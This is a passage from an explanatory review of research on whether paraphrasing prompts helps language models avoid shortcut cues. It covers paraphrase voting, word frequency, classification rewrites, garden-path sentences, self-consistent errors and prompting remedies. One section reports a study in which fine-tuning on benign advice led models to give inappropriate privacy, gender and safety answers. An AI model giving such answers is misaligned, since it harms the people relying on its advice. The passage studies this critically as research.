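| Vote on the original | 80.60 | 31.80 | 37.80 | 85.10 | 60.75 |
| Vote over paraphrases | 83.55 | 33.16 | 40.60 | 87.70 | 61.63 |
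| Full method, but with a vote on the original in steps 4 and 5 | 87.20 | 47.36 | 48.19 | 88.80 | 86.16 |
| Full method | 88.24 | 49.73 | 50.00 | 89.60 | 88.31 |

Voting over paraphrases beat voting on the original wording by 0.9 to 3.0 points, similar to what Zhou and colleagues found with eight paraphrases. Using paraphrases to choose the final answer added 0.8 to 2.4 points. Most of the full method's advantage therefore came from changing part of the solution and continuing from there.

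Paraphrases also helped to find that piece. When the program chose a random position instead, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 88.24% to 82.08%. But a random position is a weak baseline, and the comparison didn't test choosing positions where the model's predictions are uncertain given the original question, which might work just as well.

Larger models gained too. On the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition, Qwen3-32B rose from 30% to 40%, and a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 rose from 57% to 70%. These figures compare the full method with a single answer, so they don't measure how much the paraphrases contributed. On GSM8K and SVAMP, the method took roughly six to eight times as long as a single answer.

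One of Shi and colleagues' examples resembles a surface-word shortcut. Jane ends a card game with 50 points after losing 20, and the question is how many rounds she played. Llama-3.1-8B subtracted 20 from 50, although the 50 points were what she had left after the loss. The word "lost" often goes with subtraction, so it may have prompted the model to subtract. The model changed its steps when it read a paraphrase, but the example does not isolate the effect of "lost".

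The paraphrases themselves can be wrong. In a sample problem from the paper, a robe takes two bolts of blue fibre and half that much white fibre, so the total is three. One paraphrase changes the white fibre to "1.5 times as much white fabric", which makes the total five. Another makes the same mistake, and a third changes it to slightly less than double the amount. Three of the five paraphrases therefore changed the problem, despite instructions to keep every quantity the same. A vote can still give the right answer if such errors lead to different wrong answers.

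### Common and rare wordings

If some paraphrases help and others hurt, it would be useful to know which to choose. Lu, Z.L. and colleagues (2026), in *Adam's Law*, propose choosing the one with the most common words. They estimate how common a sentence is from the frequencies of its words in ordinary text. For a sentence $x$ with $K$ words, the formula is

$$\mathrm{sfreq}(x) = \left(\prod_{k=1}^{K} \mathrm{wfreq}(x_k)\right)^{1/K},$$

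where $\mathrm{wfreq}(x_k)$ is the frequency of the $k$-th word. This is the geometric mean of the word frequencies. Replacing one word in a 25-word question with a word that is ten times as common multiplies the result by $10^{1/25}$, an increase of about 10%.

Unlike perplexity, the measure ignores word order, so "They were wrong and I was right" scores the same as "I was wrong and they were right". It also gives no reason to remove "waste of time", because all three words are common.

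To test the idea, the team had GPT-4o-mini write twenty versions of each GSM8K problem, ten with rarer, more complex words and ten with more common, simpler ones. They kept the lowest- and highest-scoring versions. Three annotators with degrees related to English linguistics compared both with the original. The team kept a problem only if all three annotators were sure the meaning was the same, which left 738 of the 1,319 problems. They also prepared a set of commonsense questions. All figures are percentages.

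| Model | Maths, rare wording | Maths, common wording | Commonsense, rare wording | Commonsense, common wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 63.55 | 71.54 | 70.43 | 72.35 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60.70 | 68.70 | 67.47 | 69.74 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80.49 | 88.75 | 75.30 | 77.04 |

The models scored about 8 points higher with the common wording in maths and about 2 points higher on the commonsense questions. But both wordings were paraphrases, and GPT-4o-mini had deliberately made one of them more difficult. The paper's text and tables don't give the models' accuracy on the original maths problems. The results could mean that common wording helps, that rare wording hurts, or both.

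There is some reason to doubt that the common wording beat the original. In Shi and colleagues' experiments, Llama-3.1-8B solved 77.4% of the original GSM8K problems with one answer per problem. That is higher than DeepSeek-V3's score on the common wording, although DeepSeek-V3 is more than eighty times as large. The two teams used different prompts and selections of problems, so the figures are not directly comparable, but DeepSeek-V3's score is still surprisingly low.

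Lu and colleagues' results for the Qwen2.5 family are also odd. With the common wording, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 67.1% and the 72-billion-parameter model only 68.6%. Llama-3.3-70B scored 88.75% on the same problems, so they can't have been too hard or too badly worded for a higher score. The prompt or the scoring may have lowered some models' scores.

Lu and colleagues report that whenever a model solved the rare version of a problem, it also solved the common one. The lack of exceptions is surprising, because paraphrases often greatly lowered the solve rate in Zhou and colleagues' experiment. Repeating the test several times on each problem would be worthwhile.

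The difference may be due to readability rather than frequency. The common versions read at about a US fourth-grade level, compared with sixth grade for the rare versions. Lu and colleagues found almost no correlation between frequency and readability across the maths problems, but this doesn't rule out readability as the cause, because the two versions of each problem still differed in both. Separating the two effects would require pairs that are equally easy to read but differ in frequency.

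### Does common wording lower the model's surprise?

Lu and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument. Let $\ell(x)$ be the model's average surprise at each word piece of a text, measured as the negative logarithm of the piece's probability. They write it as

$$\ell(x) = -\ln \mathrm{sfreq}(x) + \bar{\delta}_x + \bar{\eta}_x.$$

The term $\bar{\delta}_x$ is the average error in the frequencies the model has learned, and $\bar{\eta}_x$ is the average effect of context on the surprise. For example, "time" is much less surprising after "a complete waste of" than on its own.

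Suppose that the two error terms together are at most $E_x$ for the common version $x$ and at most $E_{x'}$ for the rare version $x'$. The common version is certain to be less surprising if

$$\ln \frac{\mathrm{sfreq}(x)}{\mathrm{sfreq}(x')} > E_x + E_{x'}.$$

This condition is hard to meet. Replacing one word in 25 with a word ten times as common adds only $\ln(10)/25$, or about 0.09, to the left side. The effect of context is usually far larger, because language models learn to predict words from their context. The version with the more common word may still be less surprising in most cases, but the theorem rarely guarantees it.

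A less surprising question also does not necessarily produce a better answer. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their proof does not establish this link, and they rely on their experiments to support it.

### Translation scores and the original text

The most consistent gains in *Adam's Law* are in translation. With DeepSeek-V3, the common wording scored higher than the rare one in 99 of 100 languages on BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches a human reference. However, the human translators wrote the references from the original sentence. If a paraphrase replaces "songs" with "musical selections", a faithful translation of the paraphrase will differ from the reference and lose points. The gains may therefore be partly due to the common version staying closer to the original, rather than the model understanding it better.

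Two examples do include a score for the original. One is about songs from the film *La La Land* that were nominated for "best original song", which the common version changes to "best new tune". The Serbian translation of the common version scored 51.7 on chrF, which measures matching strings of characters, compared with 43.5 for the original and 36.7 for the rare version. The common version's translation gives the song titles in Serbian, as the reference does, while the original's translation leaves them in English. The common version's translation scored higher even though it says the songs were up for best new tune, an error introduced by the paraphrase.

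Lu and colleagues made a fuller comparison by fine-tuning a small Qwen model to translate into four languages, using either the original sentences or paraphrases in more common wording. The paraphrases gave a higher BLEU score in only one language and a higher chrF score in three. They beat the originals on both scores in all four only when the team also sorted the training examples from rare to common. The order of the examples seems to have mattered at least as much as the wording.

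### Rewriting reviews, comments and news

Tests on text classification are closer to the film review. O'Brien and colleagues tested sentiment, toxic comment and news topic classification on texts from sources that differ from the task model's usual data. They compared the model's single answer to the original text with its combined answers to the original and four rewrites. The table shows the average change in accuracy over the three tasks, in points.

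| Task model | Plain paraphrases | Rewrites in the style of familiar examples |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, fine-tuned | +4.8 | +4.5 |
| T5-Large, fine-tuned | +3.4 | +2.7 |
| Falcon-7B, prompted with 16 demonstrations | −0.1 | −0.7 |

Plain paraphrasing had a higher average than rewriting in a familiar style, which O'Brien and colleagues call the best method overall. Rewriting in a familiar style did better on sentiment and news for BERT and T5, but plain paraphrasing did much better on toxic comments, where it raised BERT's accuracy from 53.9% to 64.7%. However, the model that wrote the paraphrases scored 71.8% when the team asked it to classify the comments directly, so BERT was unnecessary for that task.

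O'Brien and colleagues suggest that larger task models benefit less from paraphrasing. Falcon is weak evidence for this, because it could barely do some of the tasks. It scored 25.9% on the restyled news articles, about the same as guessing among the four topics, and 17.0% on ordinary toxic-comment data, which has only two labels.

The study also can't show which features of the texts caused the errors. The sentiment and toxic comment tests use collections that differ from the training data in many ways at once. The news test has fewer such differences, because it uses the same articles restyled as social media posts. Rewriting these posts in a familiar style raised BERT's accuracy by only 1.2 points.

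*On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models* tested the same rewriting method on larger prompted models. The tests included film reviews with altered prompts (PromptRobust), several language tasks with deliberately corrupted text (AdvGLUE++), product reviews from the shopping site Flipkart, and medical diagnosis (DDXPlus). Each cell gives percentage accuracy before and after rewriting.

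| Test | LLaMA-2-7B | LLaMA-2-13B | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptRobust | 70.7 → 70.3 | 77.4 → 80.9 | 80.2 → 69.2 |
| AdvGLUE++ | 44.1 → 51.7 | 50.0 → 48.8 | 49.6 → 55.4 |
| Flipkart | 71.3 → 67.3 | 75.7 → 75.2 | 80.7 → 85.0 |
| DDXPlus | 14.0 → 60.0 | 21.0 → 16.0 | 37.0 → 41.0 |

Accuracy rose in six cases and fell in six. The reported jump to 60% on DDXPlus probably comes from a misprint of 16%, because the paper gives a recall of 16% for the same result, and accuracy equals recall in every other DDXPlus result. The DDXPlus set has only 100 items, so each of the other changes on it is only four or five items.

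Rewriting also had mixed results for the largest model, Mixtral, which gained about 4 to 6 points on three tests but lost 11 on the film reviews. These results do not show that rewriting stops working for larger models or that it works better for them.

### A shift towards "positive"

The researchers noticed that the models, when rewriting film reviews, often made sentences more neutral or positive in tone if the originals were not explicitly negative. Mixtral's scores on PromptRobust are consistent with this. Before rewriting, it recognised 65% of the positive reviews, and 90% of its "positive" answers were right. After rewriting, those figures were 91% and 64%. If half of the reviews were positive, the share of negative reviews that it wrongly called positive rose from about 7% to about 51%.

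Rewriting lowered accuracy for all three models on the corrupted film reviews in AdvGLUE++, from 74% to 58%, 62% to 56%, and 73% to 62%. It raised accuracy for all three on a task that asks whether a sentence answers a question, where a softer tone should matter less. LLaMA-2-7B gained the most, from 35% to 73%, while LLaMA-2-13B gained only one percentage point.

O'Brien and colleagues' results for BERT follow a similar pattern. In sentiment classification, rewriting corrected many more errors than it caused on positive and neutral texts, but caused slightly more than it corrected on negative ones. In toxicity detection, only non-toxic comments benefited. Both results could be explained by rewriting making the language softer, but the study did not test this.

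This matters when testing paraphrasing on reviews like the one that quotes the critics. A rewrite that softens everything might turn "a complete waste of time" into "not to the critics' taste", and the model would then correctly answer "positive". The model would seem to have overcome the shortcut, even if it had only become more likely to call every review positive. A fair test also needs the opposite case, such as "Critics called it a masterpiece. They were wrong, and I hated it." Removing the misleading phrase should help with both reviews, while a shift towards "positive" would help with the first and hurt with the second.

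## When does the shortcut survive a paraphrase?

Paraphrasing removes a shortcut only if the model had tied the answer to the particular words that were changed. A model can associate "two hours nobody should spend" with the same answer as "a complete waste of time", although the two phrases share no words.

### The association lies in the concept

In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) tested how far a learned habit depends on wording. They fine-tuned four open models from the Llama and Qwen families, with 3 to 8 billion weights, on 1,000 questions and answers that were sensible in their own setting. One set advised researchers to keep their data, such as the raw recordings from a wildlife survey. The team then asked 1,000 similarly structured questions in a setting where the same advice would be wrong, such as what a smart-home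 service should do with background sounds from people's homes. They used two other sets in the same way, training on choosing farm animals by sex and testing on gender equality, and training on descriptions of dangerous feats and testing on physical safety. The table shows how often another language model judged the answers to be clearly inappropriate.

| Test questions | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
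|---|---|---|
| Privacy, all four models | 0.2–2.4% | 11.9–31.2% |
| Gender equality, all four models | 0.6–3.4% | 29.2–51.1% |
| Physical safety, Qwen models | 6.3–6.9% | 17.0–18.3% |
| Physical safety, Llama models | 20.9–25.8% | 27.2–31.4% |

The test questions used much of the same vocabulary as the training questions, so the models might have been reacting to familiar words. To check, the team had GPT-5.6 Luna reword the test questions in three ways, each time keeping their goal, intent and constraints:

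1. It made the wording as different as possible from the original.
2. It avoided the 20 words that did most to trigger the learned answers. The team had found these "booster tokens" by masking each word of a question in turn and measuring how the probability of typical bad answers changed.
3. It changed the wording but kept any booster tokens.

On privacy, the wording most different from the original lowered the rate of bad answers in all four models, with larger drops in the Llama models. Avoiding the booster tokens lowered the rate about as much or slightly more, while keeping them left it closer to the rate on the original questions. So particular words contributed, but even without them the rate stayed well above its level before fine-tuning.

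The other two tasks gave different results. On gender equality, rewording greatly reduced the rate for the Qwen models, though again not to its earlier level. It had a smaller and less consistent effect on the Llama models. On physical safety, rewording had no consistent effect.

Bakman and colleagues attribute the remaining effect to how the models represent the questions internally. Before fine-tuning, the models already represented the training and test questions similarly, and fine-tuning shifted both in similar directions. When the team made the two sets less alike during fine-tuning, bad answers became much rarer in most settings. A paraphrase that keeps a question's goal and structure probably keeps much of this similarity.

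Training on 1,000 examples of one kind of advice had just changed these models' weights. A prompted model's link between "waste of time" and bad reviews comes from far more varied text, and could be weaker or more closely tied to the phrase itself. The results show that a learned link can survive thorough rewording, but not how often this happens in prompted models. Topic cues in demonstrations also survive rewording, because a paraphrased complaint about food is still about food.

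When the cue is a fact, a faithful paraphrase is even less able to remove it. Tong and colleagues had a model describe the two candidates from each scientist question in terms of an attribute that fits both, such as awards or education. They counted how often each description mentioned the keyword from the question. On average, the keyword appeared 32 to 34 percentage points more often for the scientist whose profile had supplied it than for the other. For awards, the gap was 45 to 49 points. Some of the gap may reflect accurate knowledge rather than bias, since the keyword came from that scientist's profile. Either way, a paraphrase that calls a prize by another name still refers to the same prize, which the model still associates with the same person.

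### The paraphraser makes the same mistake

A paraphraser has to interpret a passage to restate it, so if it misinterprets the passage in the same way as the task model, its paraphrase will contain the same mistake.

Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025), in *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled*, studied this with garden-path sentences, which lead the reader into a wrong first interpretation. An example is "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods." Many readers first think the man hunted the deer, then find that "the deer" is the subject of "ran", so the sentence doesn't say what he hunted.

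The team first asked questions such as "Did the man hunt the deer?" and counted "yes" as wrong. People, who saw the sentences one word at a time, were right 37.0% of the time. The best model, OpenAI's o1-preview, was right 78% of the time, but models receive the whole sentence at once. Strictly, the answer to the deer question is "not necessarily", so "yes" may be a reasonable guess about what happened rather than a misreading.

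The paraphrasing test avoids some of this difficulty. The team used a few-shot prompt to ask models to split each sentence in two. A correct result is "The man hunted. The deer ran into the woods." A program counted the result as wrong if "deer" appeared in the same sentence as "hunted". Every model did worse on garden-path sentences than on reordered versions such as "The deer ran into the woods while the man hunted", on which almost all models scored above 90%.

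Word associations also affected the results. Among the garden-path sentences, models did best when the noun was an unlikely object for the verb, as in "While the man hunted the child ran into the woods." This sentence has the same grammar as the others, but men rarely hunt children, so a model is less likely to read "the child" as the object of "hunted." Common associations can therefore influence what a paraphraser writes as well as what a task model answers.

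Amouyal and colleagues also checked whether models had trouble with the same sentences in both tasks. When a sentence that a model split correctly was paired with one that it split wrongly, the model gave the right answer to the question a higher probability for the correctly split sentence 69.6% of the time on average, compared with 50% if the two tasks were unrelated. The figure ranged from 59.5% to 77.4% across models. The errors overlap only partly, so a model will sometimes restate a sentence correctly even though it answers the question about it wrongly.

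The models date from 2024, and newer ones may handle these sentences better. Splitting a sentence is also a narrower task than free paraphrasing. But the danger for the film review is similar. If the paraphraser takes "They were wrong" to be about something other than the film, it might write "Critics called it a waste of time, and they had a point." A task model that sees only this version cannot recover the reviewer's opinion.

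### Consistent answers can be consistently wrong

A model can give the same wrong answer to several paraphrases of a prompt if they share a cue. A strong association between the cue and that answer can also make the model more confident in it and the error harder to detect.

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, first studied this with invented people. They generated 20,000 profiles in which a person's surname determined an attribute, such as birthplace, with a probability they could set; otherwise the attribute was random. They trained small models on the profiles, then asked about people not in them. As the link between surname and attribute grew stronger, standard detectors became worse at telling the models' invented answers from remembered ones, and models that had learned to say "I don't know" about unfamiliar people did so less often. Larger models,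 up to about a billion weights, did no better.

They then tested GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and two smaller open models on short factual questions. Each model answered every question ten times. To estimate how strongly a question was associated with the model's most common answer, the team looked at which Wikipedia articles mention each of them. If $A_q$ is the set of articles that mention the people and things in the question, and $A_a$ is the set for the answer, the association is

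$$J = \frac{|A_q \cap A_a|}{|A_q \cup A_a|},$$

the number of articles that mention both divided by the number that mention either.

In one question, a model had to name the academic society that elected the computer scientist Sarita Adve in 2020. It answered the Association for Computing Machinery, but the correct answer is the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. The phrase "computer scientist" has an association of 0.0785 with the wrong answer, about eight times its association with the right one (0.0099). Adve's name has almost no association with either.

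As the association grew stronger, the models rated their confidence higher and repeated the same answer more often. That alone is not a fault, because right answers are often strongly associated with their questions too. More worryingly, detectors became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. For the two smaller models, most detectors did barely better than chance on the questions with the strongest associations.

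Wang and colleagues use a simple mathematical model to explain why. Each example has a label of $+1$ or $-1$. In one region of the data, the label follows a pattern 99% of the time, and elsewhere it is random. Where the pattern favours $+1$, the average label is

$$0.99 \times 1 + 0.01 \times (-1) = 0.98.$$

A detector treats the size of a model's output as its confidence and flags any answer below some threshold. Under technical assumptions, Wang and colleagues prove that certain models that fit all their training data and generalise well give outputs close to 0.98 for new examples in this region. A threshold below 0.98 will therefore miss the exceptions, where the pattern gives the wrong answer. If 99% of reviews containing "waste of time" were negative, a model that relied on the phrase would be as confident about the rare positive review as about the negative ones. The proof covers kernel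 regression, a much simpler method than a language model, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how large it is in practice.

Errors of this kind may not disappear as models grow. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) drew 15 extra answers to each question and called an error self-consistent if all of them had the same meaning as the original wrong answer. Across nine Qwen and Llama models, self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly with model size, while other errors became much rarer. A detector that looks for disagreement between answers scored 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent errors and 0.82 to 0.92 on the others, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This gap follows partly from the definition, since self-consistent errors are those where the answers agree. But detectors that use the models' internal states instead of agreement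 also did worse on self-consistent errors.

Wang's and Tan's teams repeated the same question without rewording it, and different wordings could produce more varied errors. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports that, on average, models gave the same answer to every paraphrase of a question about 70% to 85% of the time. Some of the most consistent models had low accuracy, so agreement across paraphrases is not a reliable sign of correctness either.

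*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) found something similar in medicine. Models that applied medical concepts more consistently across related prompts were more prone to a set of known mistakes, even after accounting for their medical knowledge. The statistical support for this link across models was modest ($p = 0.036$ in the strictest test). Within a single model, consistency on a concept did not predict where the model would make mistakes.

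Removing a cue is more informative than repeating the question. Tong and colleagues built a detector that deletes the keyword with the most influence on an answer and then measures how the model responds to the remaining text. Deleting a misleading keyword that caused an error often moves the model to the right answer, while deleting a keyword that supported a right answer tends to leave the model undecided. The next table shows how well this detector works for Llama-3.1-8B on the scientist questions, alongside two agreement-based detectors that Hu and colleagues had tested on the same questions. A score of 0.5 is chance.

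| Detector | Questions where the model knew the facts | All questions |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy (disagreement in meaning) | 0.518 | 0.528 |
| SelfCheckGPT (contradictions between answers) | 0.593 | 0.580 |
| Keyword deletion | 0.910 | 0.794 |

The keyword detector had the advantage of training on answers already marked right or wrong. It scored lower than SelfCheckGPT on school mathematics (0.747 against 0.790), where an error can come from any of several steps. The comparison still suggests a better use for paraphrases of the film review. One could check whether the answer changes in those that drop the critics' phrase, instead of counting how many produce the answer "negative".

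Paraphrasing with a different model from the one doing the task may also help, since two copies of the same model are more likely to share a mistake. When Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time. The low overlap may partly reflect the Llama model's greater ability, since it is five times as large.

### Common words and common associations

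Two findings seem to support opposite choices of paraphrase. In *Adam's Law*, models did better on common wording than on rare wording. But when Tong and colleagues trained models more often on a pairing of a person and a fact, that fact later biased the models' answers more strongly towards the person. If the most common way to say that critics hated a film is also the one most closely linked with bad reviews, using it could strengthen the shortcut.

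The findings are compatible because they concern different kinds of frequency. *Adam's Law* measures how common each word is on its own, while Tong and colleagues varied how often two things appeared together. A phrase can consist of common words without pointing strongly to either answer, and a rare word such as "execrable" can point to "negative" almost every time.

Neither experiment varied both kinds of frequency, and none of the paraphrasing studies described here has tested the conflict directly. Bakman and colleagues come closest with their booster tokens, but they chose those words for their influence, regardless of how common they were. A direct test could put four versions of the critics' opinion into the same positive review:

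| | Strongly linked with bad reviews | Weakly linked with bad reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Common words | Critics called it a waste of time. | Critics said it was not for them. |
| Rare words | Critics called it execrable. | Critics found it uncongenial. |

If common words only make a review easier to understand, accuracy should be higher in the top row for both columns. If they also strengthen the cue, that advantage should shrink or reverse in the left column. The experimenter would have to measure the links beforehand, for example by asking the task model to judge each phrase alone. The phrases also differ in harshness, so the test would need many sets.

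Until someone runs such a test, the safer choice is a paraphrase in plain words that avoids the suspect phrase and its close relatives.

### The paraphrase loses the decisive words

A paraphrase can also fail by changing the meaning. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a check of 400 machine-written paraphrases of test questions. The instructions told the model to preserve every number, but 13 paraphrases (3.25%) contained different numbers from the original. If each of five paraphrases carried this risk independently, the chance that at least one had different numbers would be

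$$1 - (1 - 0.0325)^5 \approx 0.15.$$

Comparing the numbers in the original and the paraphrase gives only a rough estimate of how often the meaning changes. It misses a lost "not", and it can count a harmless change as an error. In one example, the original mentions five pen pals and says that the person stopped writing to two of them, while the paraphrase refers to "the remaining 3". The answer stays the same, but the paraphraser has already done the subtraction. This makes the problem easier for the task model, so a gain in accuracy would be weak evidence that it can handle the original.

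Both problems can occur in the film review. The original reads "Critics called it a complete waste of time. They were wrong, and I loved it."

| Paraphrase | What happened | Verdict it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Critics were mistaken to dismiss it. I loved it. | The meaning is intact. | positive |
| Critics dismissed it as a waste of time. | The reviewer's reply is gone. | negative |
| Critics and audiences disagreed about it. | The reviewer's verdict is gone. | unclear |
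| This is a positive review. | The paraphraser has answered the question. | positive |

Even a task model that reads perfectly will answer "negative" when given the second paraphrase. The mistake looks just like the original shortcut, but it comes from the paraphraser. The fourth paraphrase produces the right answer without testing whether the task model can read the review.

An automatic check could catch some of these changes, but a simple one may miss the most important ones. "They were wrong" contains no "not" or "never", so a search for missing negation words would find no problem. Software that compares texts by their shared words could approve the second paraphrase because it repeats so much of the original. A better check is to have a model answer specific questions about both versions, such as who disliked the film and whether the reviewer agreed. This should be a different model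 from the one that wrote the paraphrase, which may repeat the same misreading.

### When a paraphrase should help

The evidence suggests that a paraphrase can remove a shortcut when five conditions hold:

1. The cue is a feature of the wording, and the facts can stay the same without it.
2. The new text has no other phrase with the same association.
3. The paraphraser understands the passage.
4. The words that settle the answer survive, or others with the same meaning replace them.
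5. The task model can answer correctly once the cue is gone.

A second experiment by Wang and colleagues may be an example of the first condition. They asked about people's professions mostly with one fixed question template, so the form of the question became a cue. Stronger links between template and profession lowered accuracy and made invented answers harder to detect. Rephrasing the question would remove this cue without changing any facts, so paraphrasing is more likely to help here than with the distance in the car-wash question. The team did not test paraphrasing as a remedy.

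How often the fifth condition holds depends on the task. Tong and colleagues sorted errors by their apparent cause. On DROP, a set of questions about passages, they attributed 57.0% of errors to distraction by a competing association. On TriviaQA, they attributed only 11.2% to distraction and most of the rest to missing or false knowledge. Removing a cue could therefore help with far more of the errors on DROP. The sorting rules differed between the two sets, so these shares are only roughly comparable.

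A correct answer to just one wording can show that a model has the ability a question requires. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) tests models on strictly filtered paraphrases and takes a single fixed answer to each, so random sampling can't explain the differences. The answers were still substantially inconsistent, and some paraphrases brought out knowledge that the original wording had not. Using this knowledge requires knowing which wording to trust, but in practice the correct answer is unknown.

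Paraphrasing also adds model calls. The table assumes that the model writes and answers each paraphrase separately.

| Procedure | Model calls |
|---|---|
| One answer to the original | 1 |
| One paraphrase and one answer | 2 |
| Vote over five answers to the original | 5 |
| Vote over five paraphrases | 10 |
| Vote over five paraphrases, with a meaning check on each | 15 |

Writing all five paraphrases in one call reduces the fourth procedure to six calls. Tong and colleagues' keyword deletion can take more computation. With eight keywords, deleting each in turn and then testing the other seven takes $8 + 8 \times 7 = 64$ passes through the model. They reduced the number of passes, with almost no loss of accuracy, by first using the model's internal signals to select the most promising keywords, but this requires access to those signals.

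Paraphrasing can take more computation than the number of calls suggests, because paraphrasing calls produce longer outputs. A model can classify a 200-word review by writing one word, but a full paraphrase of that review takes about 200. Five paraphrases would add about a thousand words of output for a one-word answer.

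## What else makes a model use the whole passage?

Besides paraphrasing, remedies for shortcuts include adding an instruction, deleting part of the text, adjusting the model's internal computation and training the model further. Calibration and balanced demonstrations can also reduce bias, but neither deals with a phrase in one particular review. Anyone who can write a prompt can use the first three remedies in the table. The rest require access to the model's weights or internal values, which the companies behind GPT, Claude and Gemini do not give to users.

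| Remedy | What it needs | Must the user know the cue in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| State the goal before answering | The prompt | No |
| Present the passage as someone's opinion | The prompt | No |
| Delete irrelevant text (System 2 Attention) | The prompt | At most its type, such as a user's opinion |
| Suppress the model's response to distractions (SWEET) | The weights and about 20 pairs of problems | Only its type |
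| Correct answers using the model's layers (trajectory-guided steering) | The model's internal values | No |
| Train the model to ignore a named feature (focus instruction tuning) | Further training on labelled examples | Yes |

### Stating the goal first

A prompt can make the model state the task's goal before it answers. Jo (2026) tested this in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, using the car-wash question with the car wash 100 metres away. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered the question 20 times under each of six conditions.

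| Added to the question | Answers of "drive" |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 of 20 |
| The role of an expert adviser | 0 of 20 |
| The role, and facts about the user and her car | 6 of 20 (30%) |
| The role, and a goal-first structure | 17 of 20 (85%) |
| The role, the structure and the facts | 19 of 20 (95%) |
| All of these, plus further background | 20 of 20 (100%) |

The structure comes from advice for job interviews and has four headings: situation, task, action and result. The model has to fill them in before it recommends anything. The "task" line was about getting the car to the car wash in all 17 correct answers, and about the person in the three wrong ones. The structure makes the model write down the purpose of the trip without adding any information, and the rest of the answer builds on that line.

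The added facts were that the user was at home and her car was in the driveway. This rules out the charitable reading of the question, in which the car is already at the car wash. The model still failed to recommend driving in 14 of 20 trials, so that reading cannot explain most of its errors.

The difference between 30% and 85% is unlikely to be chance ($p = 0.001$). Jo also attributes the rise from 85% to 95% to the facts and the rise from 95% to 100% to the background, but the first rise is only two answers and the second is one.

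In a follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Jo gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the same structure in a ten-line prompt. The model answered correctly in all 20 trials and in 100 more. But when the structure was part of the 60-line prompt for Jo's interview-coaching program, the model answered correctly in 0 of 20 trials with one user profile and 6 of 20 with another.

Jo blames instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which encourage the model to answer before it reasons. In a separate manual test, one response opened with "Short answer: Walk", worked through the four headings and ended by recommending driving. The scored trials support this explanation less well. With the first profile, no response mentioned that the car has to be at the car wash, and with the second only seven did. If the model had usually reasoned correctly but too late, more responses should have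 mentioned this. The long prompt also told the model to play a job candidate and keep most answers to 30 to 60 words, so the model may have skipped the reasoning altogether.

The follow-up did not test Sonnet 4.6 on the question alone, so the newer model may account for some of the perfect score. More importantly, both studies come from one independent researcher who tested one question on one family of models. Wu and colleagues' results on impossible tasks offer broader support for the idea that a model should reason before it commits to an answer. An instruction to check the conditions first helped more than a format that required an immediate verdict.

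For the film review, a goal-first prompt might lead the model to write "Task: decide whether the reviewer liked the film", which would direct it towards "I loved it". Neither of Jo's studies tested a task like this.

### Presenting the passage as someone's opinion

A model may also ignore a passage because it remembers a different answer. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Context-faithful Prompting for Large Language Models*, tried two ways to prevent this. (They are a different team from the two Zhou teams mentioned earlier.)

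An *opinion-based prompt* attributes the passage to a narrator called Bob and asks for the answer "in Bob's opinion". A model can answer a factual question from memory, but it has to read Bob's words to know what Bob thinks. The other method uses *counterfactual demonstrations*, which are examples in the prompt where the passage contains a false fact and the correct answer agrees with the passage.

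To test these methods, the team replaced the answers in Wikipedia passages with other names. One altered passage said that Bosco, not Lady Gaga, headlined the 2017 Super Bowl halftime show. They used only questions that the model could answer correctly from memory. Let $p_o$ be the share of responses that contain the remembered answer and $p_s$ the share that contain the answer in the passage. The *memorization ratio* is

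$$M_R = \frac{p_o}{p_o + p_s},$$

so a model that always follows the passage scores zero. The table gives the ratio in percent. The opinion-based prompts also included an instruction to read the passage.

| Demonstrations | GPT-3.5, plain prompt | GPT-3.5, opinion-based | Llama-2-7B, plain prompt | Llama-2-7B, opinion-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 9.1 | 44.6 | 15.1 |
| Ordinary | 53.3 | 29.3 | 41.1 | 27.5 |
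| Counterfactual | 7.0 | 3.0 | 8.4 | 5.2 |

Ordinary demonstrations made GPT-3.5 rely more on what it had memorized. The passages in those examples agree with the memorized facts, so the model can get the example answers either by repeating those facts or by reading the passage. In counterfactual demonstrations, the passage contradicts the memorized facts, so repeating them does not give the example's answer.

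The changes did little harm when the passage was accurate. Without demonstrations, GPT-3.5 gave the right answer 92.1% of the time with the plain prompt and 90.5% with the opinion-based prompt and instruction. One test included some passages that did not contain the answer, for which the right response was "I don't know". The opinion-based prompt raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on those questions from 30.6% to 87.8%. But for Llama-2 with three demonstrations, accuracy on the answerable questions fell from 56.5% to 43.5%, probably because the model said "I don't know" too often.

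Both models are old, and the problem differs from the one in the film review. Zhou and colleagues studied conflicts between a passage and the model's memory of a fact. In the review, the misleading phrase and the words that reject it are both in the passage, so an instruction to follow the passage doesn't specify which part to trust. Asking for the reviewer's opinion by name could help because it makes clear whose view counts. But in Chen and colleagues' experiments on semantic leakage, words influenced the output even when they described somebody else.

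### Deleting instead of rewording

Weston and Sukhbaatar's *System 2 Attention* cuts users' opinions out of trivia prompts. *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026) points out that the name can mislead, because the method only rewrites the input and does not alter the attention mechanism, the part of the network that weighs earlier words.

Deletion can remove a misleading fact that a faithful paraphrase has to keep, and it can leave the remaining words unchanged. Cutting "50 metres away" from the car-wash question removes nothing that the answer depends on. But a model that would base its answer on the distance will probably keep that phrase when asked to shorten the question.

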